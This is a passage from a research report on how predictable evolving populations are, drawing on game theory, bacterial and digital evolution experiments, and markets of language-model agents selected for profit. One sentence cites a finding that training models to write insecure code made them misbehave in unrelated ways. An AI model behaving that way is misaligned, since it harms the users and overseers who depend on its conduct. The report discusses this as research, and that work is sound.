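*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that the replicator equation can imitate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired, given enough strategies and the right payoffs. One example is a game that reproduces the Lorenz system, in which small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. So if we know only that a population follows the replicator equation, we know very little about how it will behave. We can say much more if the payoffs are restricted. For instance, Lechon-Alonso and colleagues showed that in symmetric zero-sum games, the surviving strategies keep returning close to an earlier mix.

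Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, constructed a game in which the replicator equation can carry out any computation. The starting shares of the strategies encode a program and its input, and the population enters a particular region of possible shares if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. So no method can tell, for every starting point and every region, whether this population will ever enter the region.

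Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to an equilibrium is also undecidable, since it is a special case of the same question, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The regions in the proof represent the outputs of a computation, and the proof does not show that the question remains undecidable when the region surrounds an equilibrium.

The result is also narrower than it may sound in several other ways:

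- It concerns whether something ever happens. Whether the population enters a region by October 2028 can normally be settled by solving the equation accurately enough up to that date.
- It holds for some games, not for all. The proof guarantees an example with at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ strategies, and the smallest example may have far fewer.
- It applies to continuous time. For agents that update in rounds, Andrade and colleagues proved only that learning can carry out computations whose length is limited in advance.
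- It requires shares that can take infinitely many values. Twenty agents with three strategies have only 231 possible compositions, so a forecaster who knows the rules can calculate the chance of ever reaching any of them.

Chaos is a more serious obstacle to predicting real populations than undecidability is. The undecidability theorem is still a good reason to doubt any claim of a general method for proving that a population of agents will never reach some dangerous state.

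### Coarse descriptions that stay predictable

A system can be impossible to predict in detail and still be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) showed this in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on their own state and that of their neighbours. Running every step seems to be the fastest way to find out what some automata will do, but they found simpler rules that exactly predict a coarse version of many of these automata, including one automaton that can carry out any computation.

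Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. A cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. From a random start, the pattern looks random. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block counted as on only if all three of its cells are on. At every third step, a block is on if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks were on three steps earlier. From a random start, one block in 8 is on initially, one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six.

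This forecast is exact but not very useful, because it treats the seven other patterns in a block as the same and soon predicts that nearly all blocks are off. A coarse description of AI agents could have the same fault. "Some agents will do better than others" is a safe forecast because it leaves out almost everything we want to know. A useful coarse description has to keep the quantity that matters, such as the market share of the five largest owners, and that quantity may not be predictable.

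*Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population* (Lamper, Howison and Johnson, 2001) describes a more useful case. In its model, 101 agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as buying and selling, and those in the minority win. Each agent has two fixed strategies, each of which sets a choice for every possible sequence of the last three results. The agent uses whichever strategy would have done better over the last 100 rounds, and sits out if neither would have won at least 53% of the time.

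A forecaster who sees only the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers can run candidate versions of the game on the same data and select the one that fits best. The forecaster then counts how many of the recently successful strategies recommend each option. If most recommend the same one, many agents are about to make the same choice, and a large move is likely. Squared errors for next-round forecasts were typically about 40% of those from forecasting no change.

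The system became more predictable before large changes. The model could forecast both the size and direction of about half of the largest movements with unusual precision, and it could still predict the direction of most of the rest. This is encouraging because large movements are often what people most want to predict. But the forecaster had two advantages that it would not have in real markets. Its model was of exactly the same type as the system that generated the data, and the agents never reacted to its forecasts.

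### Sensitivity to the update rule, population size, mutation and network

Forecasts can also fail because they rest on the wrong model. Changing only the update rule, which determines who copies whom, can reverse the outcome. Suppose two cooperative agents earn 5 units each from a deal, two aggressive agents earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperative agent earns 3 and the aggressive agent 4. Cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones against a cooperative opponent (5 rather than 4) and against an aggressive one (3 rather than 1), so an operator who copies agents with high average earnings will end up with only cooperative agents. But an operator who replaces the lower earner of each pair with a copy of the higher earner after every deal will end up with only aggressive agents, because the aggressive agent earns more in every mixed pair.

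Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, review such reversals, which can occur when selection acts after only a few interactions. They also show that the effect of a network depends on the update rule. When agents copy their most successful neighbour, cooperative agents can survive in clusters where they mostly meet each other. When agents instead choose the best reply to their neighbours' current behaviour, the network usually makes little difference.

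Update rules can also change whether cycles grow or shrink. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared two rules:

- **Pairwise comparison:** one random agent compares itself with another and is more likely to copy it the more the other earns. In a very large population, this leads to the standard replicator equation.
- **Copying in proportion to earnings:** the operator is more likely to copy agents that earn more, and each copy replaces a random agent. This leads to an adjusted equation that divides differences in earnings by the population's average.

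The matching contest between fraudsters and screeners illustrates the difference. Suppose each screener earns 0.5, plus 1 if it catches a fraudster, and each fraudster earns 1.5, minus 1 if it is caught. In very large populations, the shares follow closed loops under pairwise comparison but spiral inwards when agents copy others in proportion to earnings. Chance pushes the shares outwards under both rules, especially in small populations. Swings between 20% and 80% therefore tend to grow under pairwise comparison at any finite size. Under proportional copying, they tend to grow if each side has fewer than about 200 agents and shrink if it has more. Someone who saw growing cycles in a test of proportional copying with 50 agents on each side could therefore wrongly predict them for a market with thousands.

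Population size also affects whether mutation makes cycles disappear. In rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, any switching to random strategies makes the swings die out in an infinitely large population, but in a finite one, chance keeps starting new swings. Suppose each agent is replaced once per unit of time on average, and 1% of replacements get a random strategy. With a million agents, each strategy's share typically strays from one third by about 0.5 percentage points, which an observer would hardly notice. With 10,000 agents, it strays by about 5 points, and the swings still follow the usual order of rock, paper and scissors.

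Stratification by ancestry is similarly sensitive. Neutral copying ends with a single founding lineage only if no new designs enter. If 5% of replacements are entirely new designs, two randomly chosen agents in a population of 20 have a 50% chance, in the long run, of descending from the same design. In a population of 1,000, the chance is 2%. A small experiment could therefore produce a dominant lineage when the same rules would not produce one in a large market.

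Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that their results on recurrence extend to groups that mix unevenly, so cycles do not require every agent to meet every other agent. But if 100 equally large groups cycle independently, their peaks and troughs mostly cancel out, and the total typically swings about a tenth as much, proportionally, as a single group does, so a regulator who saw only market-wide figures might conclude that there were no cycles.

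Some forecasts of how behavior changes when an assumption changes have held up in experiments with people. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* reports on groups of 12 people who played 100 rounds. The researchers varied only the reward for winning. Standard equilibrium theory predicts equal use of the three moves whatever the reward. Evolutionary models predict larger departures from this mix when winning earns little more than a tie, and the players' choices showed this pattern. The models therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but this alone doesn't show that they could predict its size.

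### Two simulations of predators and prey

Simulations of learning predators show how much can depend on settings that a forecaster may overlook. The classic model of predators and prey consists of the Lotka-Volterra equations:

(1/p) dp/dt = α − βq, (1/q) dq/dt = δp − γ

Here p is the number of prey and q the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ describe how hunting harms prey and feeds predators. The numbers follow closed loops, and predators peak after prey. These cycles are fragile, because if crowding slows the growth of prey even slightly, the loops spiral inwards and the numbers settle at constant values.

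*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reported cycles in predator and prey numbers in a simulation that started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey. The predators learned to hunt by trial and error, and nobody programmed the cycles directly. The cycles continued when the researchers raised the prey's birth rate from 0.006 to 0.01 per step, and when they added prey that a single predator could catch. When they switched off learning, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit.

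The match with the Lotka-Volterra equations was only approximate. The fitted value of α, which should equal the prey's birth rate, rose by 28% between the two settings, while the true birth rate rose by 67%. The test without learning is also less conclusive than it seems, because it placed predators trained at the lower birth rate in the environment with the higher one. They could have gone extinct because they were badly adapted to the new environment, which would not show that cycles require learning.

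Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026), in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, give more reason for doubt. They simulated up to 400 sheep and 400 wolves, each controlled by a small neural network. With randomly chosen ecological settings, the populations did not show sustained cycles, even when the controllers had evolved to find food and hunt. They then used an optimisation algorithm to adjust 12 settings, such as the energy that sheep get from grass and the energy that animals need to reproduce. The algorithm searched for settings that produced lasting cycles with the right delay between the sheep and wolf populations. With the tuned settings, cycles appeared and continued well beyond the period used for tuning.

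Cycles also appeared with random controllers, and were even smoother than with evolved ones. This suggests that cycles do not require skilled behaviour, contrary to what Yang and colleagues concluded from their test. The comparison is imperfect because the random sheep had grass everywhere and their numbers came close to the simulation's upper limit.

Mandl and colleagues say that their model does not discover these cycles automatically. Since the algorithm searched for cycles, finding them shows only that they are possible. Yang and colleagues did not report a comparable search, but they tested only a few of the many settings that could affect their result. Knowing what fraction of plausible settings leads to cycles would be more useful for forecasting whether a new population will cycle.

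The table lists changes in assumptions that can remove, hide or reverse each regularity, including some from the earlier models of inequality and arms races.

| Regularity | Change of assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stratification | Agents pool and share 1% of their money each round | Inequality levels off instead of continuing to grow |
| Stratification | New designs keep entering a large population | No founding lineage dominates for long |
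| Stratification | Selection follows each deal instead of average earnings | A different strategy can take over |
| Cycles | Agents sometimes switch to random strategies | Swings die out if the population is large, but chance can sustain them if it is small |
| Cycles | Agents copy in proportion to earnings instead of comparing pairs | In the matching contest, growing swings shrink if the population is large enough |
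| Cycles | Many separate groups cycle independently | The cycle is hard to see in the total |
| Cycles of predators and prey | Crowding slows the growth of prey | Swings in the Lotka-Volterra equations die out |
| Arms race | Each improvement costs more than the last | Escalation stops |
| Arms race | Improvements become more costly and attackers adapt much faster than defenders | Escalation alternates with decline |
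| Arms race | Success depends on matching the opponent's choice instead of exceeding its ability | A cycle or a chase replaces escalation |

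## Experiments that rerun evolution in bacteria, software and a music market

Models show which assumptions a forecast depends on, but not how real populations behave. The most direct way to find out what can be forecast is to start several populations from the same state, treat them alike and compare these replicate runs. If an outcome recurs in almost every run, a forecaster could have predicted it from the start. If the runs differ, more information about the starting population would not have helped, because every run began with the same population.

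The spread between runs also limits the accuracy of any forecast. If a quantity averages 100 across many runs with a standard deviation of 10, even the best forecast for a new run will typically miss by about 10. Detecting rare outcomes reliably takes many runs. An outcome with a 20% chance of occurring in each run has a 41% chance of never appearing in four runs and a 7% chance of never appearing in twelve.

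### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can revive years later.

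Researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with a reference strain and dividing the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.7 relative to the ancestor means 70% faster growth in direct competition. Fitness doesn't capture how well the bacteria do on their own, and *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows separately.

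In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the populations' average fitness w over the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, the best fits were

- **power law:** w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950
- **hyperbola:** w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only the hyperbola has an upper limit, which is 1.70. When Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately and the hyperbola underestimated it.

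Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The expected gains were so small that the researchers ran more than 1,100 competitions to measure them:

| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
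| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Both intervals | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second interval strictly tests a forecast, because the curves already used data from the first. The hyperbola clearly failed that test. The power law came much closer, and chance could explain the remaining gap (p = 0.08). Over both intervals together, the bacteria improved about 30% more than the power law predicted, which is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.035). Improvement continued at a modest pace, as forecast, but the predicted pace was probably somewhat too low.

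Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from a model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of those mutations are lost, and a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. The model predicted that populations with high mutation rates would improve faster, and they did. The curve has no upper limit but rises slowly, reaching twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years at the experiment's pace.

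Individual populations were less predictable than the average. The nine that Lenski and colleagues tested differed in fitness with a standard deviation of about 5%. At all three dates, the three fittest were populations whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold. Nobody could have known in 1988 which populations these would be. But after the populations had diverged, curves fitted separately to each one's first 50,000 generations predicted its fitness at generation 60,000 with a correlation of 0.82. A forecaster who updates during the runs can therefore predict differences between replicates much better than one who forecasts only at the start.

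The experiment has produced little evidence of cycles. Lenski and a colleague ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population and found no significant departure from a single ranking. The simple environment may partly explain this, since the low glucose level keeps the bacteria sparse and gives them few ways to affect each other.

### An ability that evolved once

The liquid also contains citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one population had evolved the ability to use it, after more than 30,000 generations in which none could. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the citrate users came to dominate their population and then diversified. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations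 had evolved the ability.

With one success in twelve runs, a forecaster can estimate the chance of success in a thirteenth only roughly, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 38%. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes three sets of reruns in which Blount and colleagues used frozen samples to restart evolution from different points in the successful population's history. Citrate users arose more often in reruns from later generations, so earlier changes in that population had made the ability easier to evolve. A forecaster in 1988 could not have known about those changes, but reruns from a recent sample could have shown that the odds had risen.

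Lenski and colleagues left this population out of the power-law forecast because using citrate changes how the bacteria affect each other, so the standard fitness test no longer works. They also excluded two populations that no longer form colonies they can count reliably. The successful forecast applies to the other nine of the twelve populations, and only as long as none of them evolves a comparable new ability. A forecaster who extrapolates the average improvement of AI agents would need a similar condition and a separate probability that some agent finds an untapped source of customers or computing power.

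### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

The *E. coli* populations have no evolving enemy. To study arms races, researchers let bacteria evolve together with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and then run time-shift tests on stored samples. In early experiments with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacteria came to resist a growing range of phages and the phages came to infect a growing range of bacteria, which is the pattern of an arms race.

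*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall and colleagues, 2011) found that the escalation slowed down when the same two species evolved together for longer. Selection continued to fluctuate, favouring different types of bacteria and viruses at different times. Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that some populations contained viruses that could infect all the bacteria, or bacteria that could resist all the viruses. These types arose but did not take over, which supports Hall and colleagues' explanation over the alternative that both sides ran out of useful mutations. It also fits the model in which attack and defence carry growing disadvantages.

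The same change seems to be common. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) reviews more than fifty articles and concludes that arms races between phages and bacteria are typically short-lived. Forecasters should therefore be reluctant to extrapolate from the first few rounds of an arms race. For example, a screening agent that checks for every known type of fraud may become slow and reject honest sellers, so marketplaces might eventually prefer agents that check only for the types that are currently common.

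The pattern also depends on conditions that a forecaster can often observe in advance:

- **Mixing:** in soil, bacteria and viruses normally show fluctuating selection. When Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, mixed the soil, an arms race developed instead. Their explanation is that mixing exposes bacteria to more viruses, so broad resistance is worth more.
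- **Nutrients:** Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that extra nutrients shifted the populations away from fluctuating selection. Bacteria with plenty of food may be better able to afford resistance.
- **Point of attack:** Jdeed and colleagues describe an experiment with six phages. Those that attach to pili, the hair-like structures that the bacteria use to move, produced fluctuating selection, because bacteria that lose their pili become worse swimmers. Phages that attach to molecules in the outer membrane produced arms races.

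In a field study of horse chestnut leaves, phages from the trees were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* contrasts this fluctuating pattern with the arms races that laboratory experiments more often find. If the contrast is general, a forecaster who relied on laboratory results would predict too many arms races.

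### Parasites and logic in digital organisms

Computer programs can also evolve, and researchers can rerun their evolution much faster than that of bacteria. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra, which Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, as one of the first such systems. Its programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processor time. Parasites soon evolved without anyone designing them. These were shorter programs that lacked the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' code instead, which was possible because any program could read another's instructions.

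A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that some programs would exploit others, without knowing what their code would look like. Agents that share tools or memory offer similar opportunities for exploitation. But we can't estimate the probability of parasitism from one striking example, because we need to know the fraction of runs in which it appears.

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory and rewards programs that perform logical operations. The most complex of these operations compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues reported in 2003 that it evolved in 23 of 50 replicate populations, by different routes. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only this operation, and it never evolved.

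With 50 runs, the forecast for a new population is much more precise than it was for citrate. The operation has about a 46% chance of evolving, with a 95% interval of 33% to 60%, if the simpler operations earn rewards, and close to zero if they don't. The rewards therefore predicted well whether the operation could evolve, but not which populations would evolve it or how.

### Competing programs written by a language model

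Kumar and colleagues used a language model as the mutation operator in this kind of experiment. Their setting was Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions and their own. A small change in a warrior's code can completely change the result of a battle.

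Each run of the algorithm starts with one warrior. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then writes and rewrites warriors to find one that beats the first. In every later round, the model searches for a warrior that does well against the winners of all earlier rounds. To keep the search from getting stuck, the algorithm sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they reach, and keeps the best of each type.

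The researchers first ran a single round of training against each of 294 warriors written by people. At least one evolved warrior beat or tied each of 96% of these opponents, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28%, because training against one opponent had produced specialists.

They then ran the full algorithm 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners of each round against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in the training. Three results stand out:

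- **Later winners were more general.** On average, they beat or tied with a larger share of the 317 opponents.
- **Behaviour became more alike across runs.** The researchers recorded how well each winner did against every opponent, and these records varied less between runs in later rounds.
- **Code did not become more alike.** The researchers converted each program's text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and these lists varied as much in late rounds as in early ones.

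The convergence in behaviour is weak. It does not appear in every run, and at the observed rate complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. A forecaster could confidently predict that later winners will be more general on average, but could predict much less about how a particular winner will do against a given opponent, and almost nothing about its code.

The runs started with different warriors, so they are not strict replicates. This makes the convergence more impressive, because the populations became more alike despite their different histories. But all 96 runs used the same language model, which may have favoured certain tactics. Runs with several unrelated models would show how much of the convergence comes from selection. The measure of code may also miss some similarities, since two programs can work the same way but have different text.

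Kumar and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners of each run. These cycles were 77% less common when each new warrior trained against up to ten earlier winners than when it trained only against the latest one. This agrees with the simulations of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which larger populations cycled less. Generality rose however many earlier winners the warriors trained against, so even the runs with many cycles made progress.

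Earlier winners cannot change in response to later warriors, so the experiment is only partly an arms race. The slowdown within each run is also partly built into the design, because as the list of opponents grows, each new one makes less difference to what the next warrior has to do.

A simple regression on the numerical representation of the code explained 46% of the variation in generality among warriors not used to fit it, without simulating their battles. Measuring generality directly takes 317 simulated battles per warrior, each lasting up to 80,000 steps. Forecasters could try the same approach with AI agents' prompts, but a prediction that explains less than half the variation would often rank two similar agents in the wrong order.

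### Neural-network agents in small and large worlds

In the experiments with Avida and Core War, the researchers decided what to reward, but Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, gave their agents no goal or reward. Each agent is a small neural network that moves around a grid and needs water, energy and biomass to survive. An agent that collects enough can reproduce, and its offspring inherits its network with small random changes. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents. The setup is closer to an ecosystem scenario than to breeding, and it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

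One of the worlds is a beach, where agents can find food on land but have to return to the sea for water. In a typical run with agents that had no sense of direction, many wandered ashore and died there, and their biomass stayed on land. By step 50,000 this had nearly doubled the food on land and left less in the sea. The last agent died around step 185,000. In a similar run with agents that had a compass, some started travelling to land and back around step 150,000. They had cleared the beach of food by step 200,000, and the population survived until the run ended at step 2,000,000.

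Bejjani and colleagues ran each setting four times in worlds of five sizes, starting with 128 agents in the smallest and 32,768 in the largest. They counted a run as successful if agents reduced the food on land by at least 10% from its peak. When agents had a compass, every run succeeded in worlds of 256 × 256 cells or more. In smaller worlds, runs succeeded less reliably and populations were more likely to die out.

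The shape of the land also affected whether populations survived. In worlds of 512 × 512 cells, agents with a compass learned to collect food from land in all four runs on an island, all four on an isthmus, three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. The remaining populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or isthmus, whereas no such simple rule works around a lake. A forecaster could therefore use the terrain to judge which worlds are risky, but a single run around the lake had roughly even odds of success.

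Four runs are too few to establish a high success rate, because all four would succeed about 5% of the time even if the true chance of success were only 47%. The researchers therefore added 32 runs in worlds of 512 × 512 cells and 64 in worlds of 128 × 128, and their analysis confirmed that larger worlds greatly reduced the rate of extinction and sped up the discovery of food on land. The runs also began with different random networks, so some of the differences between them may have been predictable from the start.

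Other measures, such as population size and how often agents eat, also varied less between runs in larger worlds. This could be partly because averages over more agents fluctuate less, but Bejjani and colleagues ran further experiments to check that this was not the whole explanation. Aaron Walsman, the project's leader, says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover. A small trial of AI agents might therefore make a large population look less predictable than it is. The trial could also give the wrong type of outcome, for instance if its population died out in conditions that a larger one would survive.

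### Parallel music markets

Replicate runs are also possible with people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment known as Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight parallel markets, each with download counts only from its own participants. All songs started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement on a grid. In the second, which used another eight markets, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made popularity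 more visible.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two markets, taken over all pairs of markets and all songs. For example, a song with a 9% share in one market and 1% in the other seven differs by eight percentage points in seven of the 28 pairs, an average of two points. As a baseline, they randomly split the participants who had not seen download counts into two groups, compared the songs' shares between the groups, and repeated this 1,000 times.

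In both experiments, all eight markets with visible download counts were more unequal than the market without them, and success was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. A forecaster could therefore predict that making popularity more visible would increase inequality and make the size of each song's success harder to predict.

Unpredictability rose partly for an arithmetic reason, because shares can differ more between markets when a few songs have very large shares. But the songs' ranks also varied widely. Songs that were popular among participants who could not see download counts rarely did badly in the other markets, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A later repeat with 2,930 participants, who differed considerably in their demographics and behaviour, gave similar results.

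Music Lab is not an experiment in evolution because it lacks heredity. Some songs succeed more than others, but they leave no offspring to inherit the traits behind their success, and no new songs appear. If we count each download as a copy, the markets resemble copying among 48 fixed types, where popularity influences which type is copied next. We can therefore learn about stratification from the experiment, but not about adaptation or arms races, which could not occur.

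### What carries over to AI agents

The bacteria's environment has stayed almost the same since 1988, which made it possible to extrapolate a curve for 10,000 generations. An operator who tests agents on a fixed benchmark might also see gains that slow but continue. In a market, a price cut or a new underlying model can suddenly change what makes an agent successful, so a forecast based on past improvement would also need an estimate of how likely such a change is.

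The waiting times in these experiments are a poor guide to AI agents because the mutations were blind. Bacteria acquire each change that an innovation requires by chance, whereas a language model can propose several coordinated changes at once. An ability that took bacteria 30,000 generations might take agents only a few. Populations of agents could also resemble each other more than separate populations of bacteria do, if their operators all use the same language model to rewrite them. Replicate runs with that model would then understate how much populations rewritten by different models might vary.

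The experiments also differ in their number of generations. The *E. coli* populations completed 60,000 generations in about 25 years, while the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, with 48 removals from a population of twenty, lasted fewer than three. The bacteria's early history may be a better comparison for short experiments with AI agents. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps during roughly the first 2,000 generations because individual mutations had large effects. Short agent experiments may likewise depend on a few large improvements, whose timing is hard to predict.

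The results of Music Lab don't depend on any of this, since they come from how people respond to popularity. If customers choose AI agents from a list that shows download counts, we should expect those counts to increase inequality and make the winners harder to predict. The effect could be weaker if customers can easily measure how well an agent works, which is harder to do with a song.

Researchers can also rerun populations of AI agents, which are much easier to copy and restart than a market of people. Suppose the online marketplace restarts 50 copies of its October archive in a closed test environment, and fraud agents get ahead of screening agents in 40 of them. The estimated chance of this happening in another test run is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. That interval covers only random differences between runs. A forecast for the real marketplace has to be less certain, because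 its customers and fraudsters can react in ways that the test environment leaves out.

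## Experiments in which language-model agents are copied and selected

Researchers have already run repeated selection experiments on small populations of language-model agents. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, whose neutral runs served as a baseline earlier in this report, all twenty agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. The researchers ran each of the three conditions ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

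In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes were not fined, but agents paid one unit for each token (word fragment) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero dropped out. To fill each vacancy, a parent was chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors, and Claude rewrote its prompt for the new agent. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and knew nothing about the payment rules, so they could not adapt on purpose.

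| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose in all ten runs with fines and in none of the ten with token charges. For a result seen in ten runs out of ten, the 95% interval for its probability in another run is 69% to 100%, so a forecaster could be fairly confident about the direction. Changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant. Judging by the comparison with that condition, selection accounts for the higher accuracy under fines and for both changes under token charges. The longer answers under fines could be due only to how Claude rewrites prompts.

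The payment rules alone would have been enough for a rough forecast. At the starting accuracy, an agent loses an average of 215 units per round under fines, and at the starting length it loses 209 under token charges. A typical founder therefore goes bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. Agents break even at 80% accuracy under fines and at 100 tokens under token charges. By the last round, the average agent was well above break-even under fines but still losing 60 units per round under token charges. This probably explains why bankruptcies were much rarer under fines, and it suggests that answers would have become even shorter in a longer run.

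### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a mechanism. A language model solves a long multiplication more reliably if it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as high within each condition, including the neutral one, so selection did not create it.

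The Price equation gives the same result. When agents were charged for tokens, those that gave short answers left more copies and were also less accurate. The selection term for accuracy was therefore negative, even though agents were not charged for accuracy.

A forecaster who measured this correlation before selection began could have predicted the direction of the change, but not its size. In the neutral runs, accuracy rose by 29 points while answers grew by 73 tokens, or about 0.4 points per token. At that rate, the 149-token reduction in the token market would have reduced accuracy by 59 points, more than the 37 points the agents had. Accuracy actually fell by 27 points, because it cannot go below zero and the relationship flattens as accuracy nears that limit.

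Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits whose connection is well known. They warn that other correlations may be harder to anticipate, citing a case in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways. Nearly all operators pay for computation, so selection for cheap answers is likely to be common. It should do the most damage where nobody checks the answers, because customers who notice errors will stop paying.

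Under token charges, some late evolved prompts contained the phrase "Silence is mandatory", while others described the agent as "a silent calculator". We could have predicted that prompts would discourage working out the answer, but we could hardly have predicted their wording.

Pilgrim and colleagues call their tasks, market rules and mutation mechanism "simple but not realistic". They used only one model and adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or set prices, so no agent's earnings depended on what the others did. The experiment was therefore unlikely to produce cycles and could not produce an arms race.

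### How much selection speeds up the loss of lineages

The counts of surviving founding lineages also give an estimate of how much selection sped up the loss of lineages. The comparison in the next table is calculated from figures that Pilgrim and colleagues published, but does not appear in their paper. The last column gives the number of removals after which neutral copying would, on average, leave as many lineages as the experiment did.

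| Condition | Removals per run | Lineages expected under neutral copying | Lineages observed | Neutral removals needed for the observed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Fines for errors | 19 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 60 |
| Charge per token | 48 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 420 |

Per removal, lineages disappeared about three times as fast under fines as under neutral copying, and about nine times as fast under token charges. A forecast based only on turnover would have been off by less than one lineage in the neutral condition and by about five in each market. When we expect selection, the neutral formula is more useful as an upper limit on the number of remaining lineages than as a best guess. We could estimate how much selection speeds up the loss from a few pilot runs, but the estimate would apply only to markets with similar rules.

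Lineages can disappear quickly even when prompts have no effect on the agents' success. The experiment chose parents from the five agents with the highest profit per round, so an agent that got lucky early could become a parent several times. The lineage counts show that some agents left many more descendants than others, but to show that inherited differences were responsible, we also need the changes in accuracy and token use that distinguished the markets from the neutral runs.

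The largest lineage made up 93% of the final population under token charges and 47% under fines, against 32% in the neutral condition. A forecast that one lineage would almost completely dominate under token charges would therefore have been right in most runs. Predicting which founder will dominate is harder, but it may be possible because the founders' prompts already differed. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check how often the founder with the shortest answers became the ancestor of the final population.

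### Bias in the model that rewrites the prompts

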